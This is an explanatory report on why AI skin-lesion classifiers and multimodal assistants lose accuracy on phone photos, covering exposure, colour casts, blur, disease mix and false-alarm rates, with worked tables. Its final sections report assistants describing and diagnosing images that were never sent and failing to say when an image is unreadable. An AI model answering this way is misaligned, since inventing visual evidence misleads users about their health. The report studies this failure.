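A phone's automatic exposure usually aims for a middle tone across the frame, so it tends to darken close-ups of pale skin and brighten close-ups of dark skin. Tone mapping often adjusts each area of the image separately and brightens shadows more than the rest. The software can't reliably distinguish a dark lesion from a shadow, so it may lighten the lesion relative to the skin around it.

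### One mole in pixel values

Suppose a phone records the red, green and blue of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The values below are invented. The second column shows each value multiplied by 1.4, as a simple model of overexposure, with any result above 255 reduced to 255.

| | Normal exposure | Brightened |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 200, 160, 135 | 255, 224, 189 |
| Faint outer rim of the mole | 185, 140, 115 | 255, 196, 161 |
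| Dark centre of the mole | 90, 60, 50 | 126, 84, 70 |

The nearly black centre has become a medium brown, which is common in harmless moles. The rim and the skin now have the same value in the red channel, so it no longer shows where the mole ends, and darkening the picture afterwards won't restore the difference.

Brightening can make a malignant lesion look benign, as it did in the dermoscopic example from Bungert and colleagues. If a classifier has learned to associate dark, uneven lesions with cancer, brightening weakens both cues. A person may notice that the whole picture is too bright and allow for it, but a classifier will do so only if it has been trained to.

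A colour cast can also change measured skin tone a lot. Suppose the man with the bedside lamp has the skin tone in the table, but the phone removes only part of the lamp's yellow, recording his skin as RGB 200, 150, 100. Its lightness (L*) falls only from 69 to 66, but its yellowness (b*) rises from 19 to 34. His individual typology angle therefore drops from 45° to 25°, which moves him from "light" past "intermediate" to "tan" on the usual scale.

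### Blur, brightness and colour, one at a time

Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, measured how much of each kind of image damage a classifier can tolerate. They trained two widely used image networks, Wide ResNet and Inception v3, to separate melanoma from other lesions on dermoscopic images from ISIC, a public archive. They then degraded the test images in one respect at a time, choosing the levels by eye after studying phone pictures of moles.

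| Change to the test images | AUC (Wide ResNet / Inception) | Specificity at 84% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 0.91 | 85% / 83% |
| Blur, 1 pixel | 0.91 / 0.90 | 83% / 81% |
| Blur, 2.17 pixels | 0.85 / 0.85 | 74% / 71% |
| Blur, 4.5 pixels | 0.62 / 0.72 | 35% / 49% |
| Sideways motion blur, 5.5 pixels | 0.78 / 0.82 | 63% / 67% |
| Brightness × 0.6 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 72% / 64% |
| Brightness × 0.8 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 82% / 80% |
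| Brightness × 1.2 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 82% / 82% |
| Brightness × 1.4 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 74% / 76% |
| Red lowered by 37 (bluer image) | 0.87 / 0.87 | 77% / 76% |
| Red lowered by 74 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 67% / 66% |
| Red raised by 74 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 77% / 74% |
| Saturation × 1.75 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 83% / 81% |

(The blur figures are the standard deviation of the smearing.)

Petrie and colleagues called a drop in performance unacceptable if it exceeded the gap between expert and average dermatologists in earlier research. By that standard, both networks tolerated a blur of 1 pixel but not 2.17, brightness between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original but not 0.6 or 1.4, and a cut of 18.5 in the red values but not 37. The true limits lie between the tested levels. More vivid colours had little effect, while blur had the most, which suggests that the networks relied heavily on fine detail. Motion blur had less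 effect, perhaps because it smears detail in only one direction.

A warm bulb's effect on color is closer to the red shift than to the blue one, and the red shift reduced the networks' performance less. The man's main problems are therefore probably dim light and poor focus. But if his phone overcorrects for the bulb, his skin will look too blue, which is the more harmful shift.

The specificity figures probably understate the danger to a user. They were calculated with the threshold reset for each kind of damage so that the network still catches 84% of melanomas, but a released app normally keeps one threshold. If blur lowers its scores, the app will miss cancers, and the table doesn't show how many. Defects in real photos also occur together, since a dim room makes a picture dark, noisy and blurred. Petrie and colleagues did not test combinations, and they did not know how often phone photos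 reach each level of damage.

Networks in other experiments have been fragile too. In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues started with 319 dermoscopic images with biopsy results, 194 of melanomas and 125 of harmless moles. They made one altered set to imitate low-quality pictures and another with small changes that should not affect a network's answer. All four networks they tested had trouble with both sets. The team keeps the diagnoses private and scores other developers' predictions itself, so nobody can train on the answers.

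### Two photos of the same mole

Even a good photograph can change a model's answer. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks that matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from harmless moles. One test collection, from a veterans' hospital, included 79 lesions with more than one photograph. For 24 of them (30%), the main network flagged the lesion in one photograph but not in another.

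Some of the repeat clinic pictures may have held different information, because angle and magnification can vary, but the network also changed its answer between pictures that looked much alike. When Young and colleagues digitally rotated or mirrored the images, or adjusted their brightness and contrast, the answer changed for 16 of 101 lesions in the same collection. The effect of rotation is the most surprising, because a mole has no correct orientation. Across all their test sets, such changes produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

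Most of the changes in score were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. They mattered because the network flagged every lesion with a melanoma score above 20.9%. A mole that scores 20% in one photo and 22% in the next goes from "no concern" to "see a doctor". Someone who takes one photo and reads "no concern" can't tell that the score was close to the cutoff.

### The same lesion on different phones

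The best paired comparison is *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023), which tested DERM, a medical product from the British company Skin Analytics that classifies dermoscopic images. The researchers, several of whom work for Skin Analytics, photographed suspicious lesions in UK clinics with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10, each fitted with the same dermoscopic lens.

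DERM's AUC hardly differed between the two iPhones and the Samsung. For biopsied lesions, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 for squamous cell carcinoma and from 0.87 to 0.90 for basal cell carcinoma, with the Samsung slightly lower on both. But DERM gave a lesion the same label on both iPhones only 73% of the time, and on the Samsung and either iPhone only 60% to 62% of the time.

Both results can be true because a camera that lowers every score a little leaves the AUC unchanged but moves some lesions below a fixed threshold. Marsden and colleagues suggest this as one explanation and propose setting thresholds for each phone. The difference between phones was largest for atypical moles. DERM marked 19 of 22 as atypical or worse in pictures from the iPhone 6S, 13 of 22 from the iPhone 11 and 8 of 21 from the Samsung.

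Some of the disagreements would make no difference to a patient, such as a switch from one cancer label to another. Sensitivity for all cancers together stayed between 95% and 96% on every phone. But the lens supplied its own light and fixed the distance, so results would probably differ more between bare phones used at home, though this study doesn't show that.

In *An artificial intelligence-enabled smartphone app for real-time pressure injury assessment*, Lau, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested an app that grades bedsores by stage, varying both the phone and the lighting but using only ten wound pictures. They printed the pictures, stuck the cut-outs on a forearm and pointed three Android phones at them, in indoor light of 125 lux and again at 58 lux. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 90%, a difference of one picture, which was a stage 3 wound that the Samsung Note 10+ graded correctly in the brighter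 light.

The test could have missed a large effect, although Lau and colleagues call the app reasonably robust. Eight right out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Both light levels were fairly dim, and the test used flat prints, which have no depth or wet shine. The ten pictures may also have been easy, since the same model was right on only 63% of 144 validation photos.

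The choice of phone doesn't always matter. *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* (2026) describes an app that reads Covid test strips. The researchers compared photos of the same strips taken with several phones and found no consistent effect of the phone. Test strips are much easier to interpret than skin, though, because they are designed to show a clear line on a white background.

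Paired photographs of skin remain scarce, partly because of how researchers collect images. Alves, Moreira and colleagues (2019) report in *Automatic Focus Assessment on Dermoscopic Images Acquired with Smartphones* that public dermoscopic collections usually discard poor pictures, keep one image per lesion and don't record the device. To get matched sharp and blurred images, they had to take their own pictures with 11 phones. Tests of finished apps can also lack paired photographs. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) used only an iOS phone, so it could not compare iPhones with Android devices.

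### Do patients' own photos cause more errors?

Saade et al., in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, collected three sets of photographs from each of 360 patients and compared dermatologists' remote diagnoses with those made in the clinic. The diagnoses matched for 79% of patients when patients took the photos unaided, 84% when they first had a few minutes of training, and 87% when a resident (a doctor in specialist training) took the photos.

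The closest test of an AI model found a much smaller difference. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) ran a Google skin model on cases from Stanford's clinics. The panel's leading diagnosis was among the model's top three for 74% of cases with clinicians' photos and 71% of those with patients' photos, a difference that chance could explain. Of the picture-quality measures, only a large area of clothing or background was associated with more errors. Camera model made no visible difference, but it was recorded for only about a tenth of the cases.

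This is evidence that the camera isn't to blame for every error, but it doesn't show that home photos are harmless. The two sets came from different patients, and the cases photographed by patients seem to have been easier. Stanford's dermatologists were right on 87% of them, compared with 79% of the cases photographed by clinicians. Among cases where all three panel dermatologists agreed, the model was right on 82% of those photographed by clinicians and 72% of those photographed by patients. The researchers had also removed cases that the panel could not diagnose, some because of poor image quality. And the model could use up to six photographs along with answers about symptoms and medical history, so one blurred picture mattered less than it would for the man with the lamp.

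### Multimodal models and damaged images

The main test of general models used scans and photographs of the eye instead of skin. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, asked five models whether an image was normal or diseased. These included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old, and MedGemma, Google's open medical model. For each of three scan types, the researchers took 200 images, half of them normal, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation.

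Weak damage, which left the images readable, lowered average accuracy by 3% on brain MRI, 9% on retinal scans and 10% on chest X-rays, relative to the original scores. Those scores were only 60% to 65%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. A model's response to a given defect is hard to predict. Cropping the MRI images, for example, raised Claude's accuracy by 13%.

On damaged X-rays, the Claude models caught more disease but were no more accurate overall, probably because they misclassified the damage as signs of disease. MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% on ordinary retinal photographs with natural defects. These photographs are the closest in the study to phone pictures, though a retinal camera takes them under controlled light.

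The strongly damaged images were impossible to judge, and the models should have said so. On average, they did this for 19% of the MRI images, 13% of the retinal scans and 12% of the X-rays. Any diagnosis based on the rest would be a guess and could lead to a silent failure. The wording of the request made a large difference. With an ordinary prompt, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of the MRI images with heavy noise, but only 5% when it had to answer in a fixed format. A developer who asks an assistant for only a label may therefore be removing the warning.

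Training a model on medical data doesn't guarantee that it will handle corrupted images well. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that one medical model averaged 73% on clean images and 45% on corrupted ones, even after further training on a small share of the data. Neither study tested phone photographs of skin, and newer assistants may perform differently.

### What correction can and can't do

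Developers commonly train a model on distorted copies of each image so that it learns to give the same answer for all of them. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues tested this method and two others on three networks. One of the others averages the model's answers over several altered copies of the user's picture. The other, anti-aliasing, smooths the network's internal signals so that a slight shift of the image matters less. All three methods made the answers more stable, but the gains were minor for real repeat photographs and larger for artificial changes. Young and colleagues also averaged over altered copies, which did not raise their network's AUC.

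The likely reason is that real photographs differ in ways that standard distortions leave out, such as reflections, camera angle and how the skin stretches. Training on varied real images may work better. Rikhye and colleagues think that diverse training data may explain why their model, trained on 194,461 images, could handle patients' photos.

Colour correction tries to remove the lamp's tint before the model receives the picture. One common method, *shades of grey*, estimates the tint from the image itself. For each colour channel it calculates:

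estimate = (average of valueᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain average of the channel, and a larger p gives bright pixels more weight. The method then rescales the three channels so that their estimates are equal, because it assumes that an untinted scene would be grey on average.

That assumption fails for a close-up of skin. If the man's forearm fills the frame with a uniform 200, 150, 100, the three estimates are 200, 150 and 100 whatever the value of p. Making them equal turns his skin grey, because the method removes the skin's colour along with the lamp's. A mole would still differ from the skin around it, but redness across the whole picture would vanish.

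Muhaba, Dese and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic skin disease diagnosis using deep learning*, applied a colour correction method called shades of grey to pictures taken in Ethiopia with four phone models. Without patient information, their classifier was right on 88% of test images. They cite earlier papers for the correction's benefit but report no results without it, so their study can't show how much it helped.

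A reference colour card avoids the guess. The user places a card with patches of known colour beside the lesion, and the software works out what the light did to them. Suppose a grey patch should read 200, 200, 200 and comes out as 200, 187, 148 under the lamp. Multiplying green by 200/187 and blue by 200/148 restores the patch, and it also turns the man's skin from 200, 150, 100 back into 200, 160, 135. (Real software usually fits several patches at once.)

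The card has to lie in the same light as the skin, without glare or shadow, and few people have one at home. It also can't repair blur or restore values cut off at 255. If the lamp gave almost no blue light, multiplying the blue channel mostly amplifies noise. The only real fix for these pictures is to retake them. Some apps already check for such problems. Before classifying a picture, SkinVision tests whether it is sharp and centred and whether the lesion stands out, according to *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (2023).

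## Accuracy outside curated image collections

Most models do worse on pictures from patients and working hospitals than on curated collections, for which researchers selected clear images of a limited range of diseases. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found the highest AUCs in specialist settings and the lowest in smartphone settings. Poor photography explains part of the gap, but the mix of diseases, the number of possible diagnoses and the framing of the picture also change together in ordinary use. Studies that try to separate these changes suggest that the diseases often affect accuracy more than the camera does.

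### One classifier on four sets of pictures

Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022), in *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, tested the 2021 version of ModelDerm on four sets of images. ModelDerm, which was also one of the classifiers in the DDI tests, scores 184 skin diseases. Two of the test sets, Edinburgh and SNU, came from hospitals. The third contained every usable picture from 18 months of posts on a Reddit forum about melanoma, and the fourth contained photos that patients had sent to dermatologists for remote diagnosis.

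| | Edinburgh | SNU | Reddit | Remote diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Professional | Doctor | Patient | Patient |
| Images | 1,300 | 2,101 | 1,282 | 340 |
| Different diseases | 10 | 133 | 62 | 87 |
| Share malignant | 37% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| AUC for cancer | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | too few cancers |
| Right diagnosis first | 64% | 55% | 39% | 47% |
| Right diagnosis in top three | 84% | 78% | 67% | 67% |

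Poor image quality explains little of the fall in AUC. The researchers classed 495 of the Reddit photos as inadequate, but excluding them raised the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.81.

Picture quality had a much larger effect on how many suspected cancers the classifier caught. At the more sensitive of its two thresholds, it flagged 74% of suspected cancers in adequate photos and 53% in inadequate ones. The 53% is a rough figure because the inadequate photos include only about 38 suspected cancers. Specificity was higher in the inadequate photos, at 83% compared with 73%. Poor photos apparently lowered the classifier's scores, so it cleared a larger share of both suspected cancers and other lesions. Six general physicians viewing the same photos named the right disease first about as often in the inadequate photos (38%) as in the adequate ones (36%).

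About 10% of the images in the remote-diagnosis set showed diseases that were not among the classifier's 184 labels, so all its answers for them were wrong. Without those images, its first answer would have been right about 52% of the time instead of 47%. In an earlier study, dermatologists were right 60% of the time on the full set.

Some of the drop in accuracy on the Reddit pictures may come from the labels. Biopsies confirmed the cancers in the hospital sets, whereas five specialists labeled the Reddit pictures by vote and may sometimes have been wrong.

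The classifier still did better than laypeople who searched the internet. In a test by Han and colleagues, 32 laypeople using internet searches put the right diagnosis first for 19% of the Reddit pictures, compared with 39% for the classifier and 37% for the physicians. A model can therefore score well below its hospital results and still be more accurate than a user's own web search.

### What people photograph

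Most image collections start with patients who have already reached a clinic, often for a biopsy. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) instead recruited people who were searching online about skin problems. For eight months from March 2023, Google showed adverts to US adults who searched on a phone for terms such as "rash pictures" or "mole with irregular border". Those who clicked could donate up to three photos and answer questions about themselves and their symptoms. The resulting Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) holds 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions.

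The collection looks very different from a clinic's archive. In 54% of cases, the problem had started within the past week. Rashes, infections and contact dermatitis make up over 70% of the collection, while growths, whether harmless or cancerous, make up less than 5%. Most published skin models separate cancers from harmless growths, so their scores are little help in judging how well they would answer most of these people's questions.

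SCIN isn't a perfect sample of users either. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advert contributed, and women and younger adults are over-represented. Chronic diseases are scarce, probably because people who already have a diagnosis search for treatments instead. Fewer than 1.5% of contributors have skin in the three darkest steps of the Monk scale.

SCIN's labels also have limits. In most cases a single dermatologist made the diagnosis from the photos and whatever the contributor had typed, so a model scored as correct is agreeing with a doctor who never saw the patient in person. Sometimes dermatologists could not name even a possible diagnosis. When one dermatologist saw only the images, 41% of cases were undiagnosable, compared with 7% when three dermatologists also had the contributor's answers to ten questions. Because the second group had more doctors as well as more information,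 the answers alone can't explain the difference. Image sharpness was barely related to the dermatologists' confidence.

To measure the effect of disease mix, Rikhye and colleagues resampled their Stanford cases so that each condition was as common as in the data used to develop Google's model. The model's top-three accuracy rose from 74% to 84% on clinicians' photos and from 71% to 79% on patients' photos. Disease mix therefore changed accuracy by eight to ten percentage points, compared with three to five for who took the photo. Resampling changed dermatologists' accuracy by only two points in either set. The researchers also raised the model's accuracy on the original mix, to 86% on clinicians' photos and 84% on patients' photos, by giving it more examples of rarer conditions and retraining only its final layer, which takes far fewer resources than building a new model.

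The newest test on SCIN pictures is Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*. Three dermatologists had labelled each of its 78 cases. The researchers set one of them aside, combined the other two into a reference, and checked how often the third dermatologist and each model agreed with it. They then repeated this for the other two dermatologists. With photos alone, the results were:

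| | First diagnosis matches the pair's leading one | Any diagnosis matches any of the pair's |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 28.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 29.1% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.1% | 55.1% |

Gemini was about level with a dermatologist on the strict measure and slightly behind on the loose one. With 78 cases, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. The dermatologists' 28.6% is low partly because the selection favoured contested cases and partly because the labels are so specific that ringworm of the body and ringworm of the foot count as different diagnoses. That makes the comparison fair to the models, but it doesn't show how often anyone was right. SCIN has also been public since 2024, so the models may have seen some of its images in training.

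Dolphin and Knowles chose cheaper models over the flagship models of the time and describe their results as a lower bound on current ability. The companies have since released newer models.

### The Yale consultation study

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four open models on three public image collections and on 5,811 consultations, with 46,405 photographs, from Yale's hospital dermatology service. An answer counted as right if the reference diagnosis was among the model's three suggestions. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 and two of the open models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med.

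| | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermNet (online atlas) | 42.3% | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 32.4% | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| SCIN | 48.6% | 39.5% | 7.8% |
| Yale, images only | 24.7% | 13.4% | 4.1% |
| Yale, images and referral note | 38.9% | 28.8% | 27.5% |

GPT-4.1 did best on SCIN, the collection of amateur photos, and worst on the hospital's pictures, some of which the dermatology team had taken. Poor photography is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, though the hospital pictures varied in lighting and framing, and many showed several lesions or a distracting background.

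The larger share of severe cases at Yale explains a little of the accuracy gap. About 44% of the Yale cases were severe, compared with about 19% in the public collections, and GPT-4.1 was right on 29% of the non-severe cases and 20% of the severe ones. If only 19% of the Yale cases had been severe, its overall score would have been about 27% instead of 25%. The rest of the gap must have other causes. The mix of diseases may contribute, since the hospital saw many drug reactions. The reference diagnoses may also contribute, because SCIN's labels come from the pictures themselves, while a hospital dermatologist can use information that no photo contains.

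A language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. In a check against dermatologists, it rejected nearly a fifth of the answers they had accepted, so true accuracy may be somewhat higher than shown in the table. The model was about equally strict on public and hospital cases, so its strictness can't explain the accuracy gap between them.

### How a note helps and misleads

Adding the referring doctor's note raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 25% to 39% and LLaVA-Med's from 4% to 27%. Most of LLaVA-Med's correct answers must therefore have come from the note rather than the image.

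Some notes proposed a diagnosis, while others only described the patient. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 47% with notes that proposed a diagnosis and from 24% to 32% with descriptive notes. But of the cases GPT-4.1 had diagnosed correctly from the images, it got 33% wrong after reading a descriptive note and 23% wrong after reading one that proposed a diagnosis. For LLaVA-Med, the corresponding figures were 57% and 71%.

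Jiang and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of cases, which makes the harm sound larger than it was. Their accuracy figures are consistent only if the percentages refer to cases the model had already diagnosed correctly. Across all cases with descriptive notes, GPT-4.1 gained the right diagnosis in about 16% and lost it in about 8%. Some of the losses may also be ordinary variation between the model's answers.

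The researchers conclude that models rely too heavily on misleading notes. This is plausible, but they don't test it directly by reporting accuracy separately for notes that proposed a wrong diagnosis. The question matters for consumer uploads because users write their own notes and may propose a diagnosis without medical training, as in "is my eczema back?"

Even accurate background information doesn't help every model. When Dolphin and Knowles added details such as age, symptoms and duration to the SCIN photos, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the loose measure rose from 57% to 64%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview's fell from 68% to 65%. Both changes are small for a sample of 78 cases.

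### Missing the severe cases

A user may not need the exact diagnosis if the model can identify a case as urgent. From the Yale images alone, MedGemma-4B identified 46% of the severe cases, the highest sensitivity of any model, and GPT-4.1 identified 36%. On SCIN, where GPT-4.1's diagnoses were most accurate, it identified only 16% of the severe cases, a weakness that a good average score on common rashes can hide.

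Adding the note raised GPT-4.1's sensitivity to 59% but lowered its specificity from 73% to 60%. LLaVA-Med's sensitivity rose to 65%, but its false alarms also rose, to 51% of the non-severe cases, so its flag was weak evidence that a case was severe.

Dermatologists also rated a small sample of the open models' answers. Correct answers described the visible features of the disease specifically, while wrong ones were often medically sound in general but vague about the image. For MedGemma-4B on the Yale cases, correct answers scored above 4 out of 5 for specific detail and wrong answers scored about 1.2. Jiang and colleagues infer that the models fail mainly at extracting visual detail, not at reasoning about it. The ratings fit that explanation, though dermatologists may also rate a description lower when they can see that the diagnosis is wrong.

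The Yale figures do not predict how well an assistant works at home, because clinicians took the photos, the patients were in hospital, and GPT-4.1 is now several generations old. The study's most useful result is that the same models scored very differently when the cases changed.

### Where models match doctors

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot et al., *JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of AI. The researchers collected 1,117 cases, deliberately including rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality. In each test, a doctor assigned each of 100 cases to one of nine diagnostic categories, and 652 doctors took part. The researchers compared the doctors with an older neural network and with PanDerm, a *foundation model*, meaning one trained on a very broad set of images before being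 adapted to a particular task.

| | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Doctors with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic image, ordinary photo and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| Doctors with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

PanDerm did better than doctors with less than three years of experience and about as well as those with three to ten. It did even better at separating malignant from benign lesions, for which The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports an AUC of 0.91 and a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the doctors.

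PanDerm's results have two limitations for someone using a phone. Its reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82. With a specificity of 94%, this implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so the model missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions at the threshold used. It also performed best on dermoscopic images, which few people can take at home, and adding ordinary photos and patient details made its performance worse.

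A classifier can be reasonably accurate on phone pictures if it has trained on similar ones. Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, trained one on smartphone images of biopsied lesions at Duke University, some taken through a dermoscopic lens. It was right on 71% of 488 test images, and three dermatologists were right on 78%, 70% and 72%. Adding information from patients' medical records left its AUC at 0.79. But the training and test images came from the same department, so the classifier faced little distribution shift. Also, 57% of the lesions in the collection were malignant, a far higher share than among people who photograph a mole at home.

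### Ten skin cancer apps

In a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026, Murad Alam of Northwestern University and colleagues ran pictures of lesions from 193 patients through ten AI skin cancer apps that people could download in April 2026. None of the apps reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

According to the Russian science-news report *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), the sensitivity of AI skin-cancer apps for cancers and precancerous lesions ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%. Their specificity ranged from 0%, meaning that an app flagged every harmless lesion it was shown, to 80%. Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90% and one met the separate threshold for specificity, but none met both.

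Results for melanoma varied even more. One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas, according to Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Although the sample is small, an app that normally caught more than about 17% of melanomas would be very unlikely to miss all 20. Two other apps caught every melanoma, but their specificity was at most 15%. Those perfect scores are much less impressive than they look, because an app that flagged everything would also catch every melanoma.

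The photos came from clinics, so the study tests the apps more than home photography, and users' bad lighting can't explain the poor results. The study doesn't show how much worse the apps would do with a photo of a forearm taken at home under a yellow lamp, or whether general assistants would do better than dedicated apps.

### What an alarm means when cancer is rare

Because of prevalence shift, even an app that met both targets would raise mostly false alarms among ordinary users. The share of alarms that are right is called the *positive predictive value*:

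share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the ten-app study, about 43% of the lesions were concerning. (The reported sensitivities fit 83 concerning lesions out of 193, since 35 of 83 is 42.2% and 80 of 83 is 96.4%.) The table compares that study group with a hypothetical group of users in which 1% of lesions are concerning. The app has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups.

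| Per 1,000 lesions | 43% concerning | 1% concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning lesions flagged | 387 of 430 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 114 of 570 | 198 of 990 |
| Alarms that are right | 387 of 501 (77%) | 9 of 207 (4%) |
| All-clears that are wrong | 43 of 499 (9%) | 1 of 793 (0.1%) |

The app would need a specificity of about 99% for half of its alarms in the second group to be correct. At 15%, the specificity of the apps that caught every melanoma, it would flag more than 840 of the group's 990 harmless lesions.

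The hospital datasets in Han and colleagues show the same effect with real data. At the more sensitive threshold, the classifier's specificity was 52% on the Edinburgh images, compared with 92% on SNU. Yet a slightly larger share of the lesions it flagged were malignant in the Edinburgh set (55% against 51%), because 37% of all Edinburgh lesions were malignant, compared with 9% of SNU lesions. If 9% of the Edinburgh lesions had been malignant, only about one in six of those flagged would have been malignant.

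The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure depends on who uses the app. People who upload a mole because it has changed probably have a higher risk than people who scan every mole they have. In the Reddit set, the specialists judged about 10% of the pictures malignant. At that rate, a third of the hypothetical app's alarms would be correct.

An app with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the 1% group, it raises 22 false alarms for each concerning lesion it finds, which might be acceptable if every alarm led to a quick look by a doctor, but much less so if it led to a biopsy or weeks of worry. An all-clear is easier to misread. It is right 99.9% of the time in this group, but telling everyone that their lesion is harmless would be right 99% of the time. The app still gives an all-clear to one in ten people whose lesion is concerning.

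## Why multimodal assistants answer without adequate visual evidence

A multimodal assistant can name a skin disease without using the photo, because its language model can produce a likely diagnosis from the question alone. In tests published in March 2026, when no picture was sent, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude 4.5 models described one anyway more than 60% of the time on average. The newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 still do this often, though much less when the prompt makes them check the image first. These tests used missing, blank or wrong images, so they don't show how often this happens with a real but poor photo of skin.

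### From picture to sentence

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a multimodal model. A learned *projection* converts the vision encoder's numerical output into the form the language model uses for words. In the models studied, the converted image comes before the user's question. The language model then writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of everything before it.

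A multimodal assistant replies "I can't tell from this picture" if training has made that reply more likely than a diagnosis. The standard design has no component that checks whether the image contains enough information to answer the question. If a man photographs his mole by the light of a bedside lamp and asks whether it is dangerous, the assistant is likely to reply "it looks harmless, but watch it for changes" whatever the picture shows.

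Training does surprisingly little to prevent this, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Standard training lowers the average of −log p(a | q, v), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a, given question q and image v. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it:

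loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose 90% of the moles in the training data are harmless and the image always determines the answer. Using the image then lowers the loss by 0.47 bits per example, compared with 1 bit if half the moles were dangerous. If 99% are harmless, the gain is only 0.08 bits. Dangerous moles matter most to the user, but they are too rare to have much effect on the average loss.

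Ahmed and colleagues also point out that ordinary training data don't pair questions with blank or wrong images, so a model's response to such inputs doesn't affect its training loss. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had been given the most likely image for that question. The equation is proved for ideal models, but their account of real models is a hypothesis.

### Descriptions of images nobody sent

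*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a mirage as a description of a non-existent image, given without any sign of doubt. To count mirages, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about pictures, with 10 in each of 20 categories, including skin lesions, chest X-rays, birds and licence plates. They sent only the text of each question, without a picture. GPT-5 then checked the replies, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt counted as a mirage.

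All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average rates above 60%. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. When asked about the form of a skin lesion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a raised, flat-topped patch more than 1 cm wide with scaling or crusting. When asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

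In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues imitated a failed upload. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, though none was, and asked for a description and final diagnosis of "my skin mole". They ran the test 200 times, and melanoma was among the common answers. They then did the same for four other kinds of medical image. Some replies were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall more named a disease.

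The wording of the question may explain the melanomas, since people often ask about a mole because they fear cancer. Ahmed and colleagues add that pictures tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality when asked to interpret a chest X-ray that did not exist.

The rates come from the programming interfaces that app developers use. In the companies' chat apps, the models detected the missing picture more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the rates to similar levels. Someone who forgets to attach a photo in ChatGPT is therefore at less risk than these figures suggest. The risk is greater in a skin app that runs on one of these models, because its software might report an attachment that never arrived.

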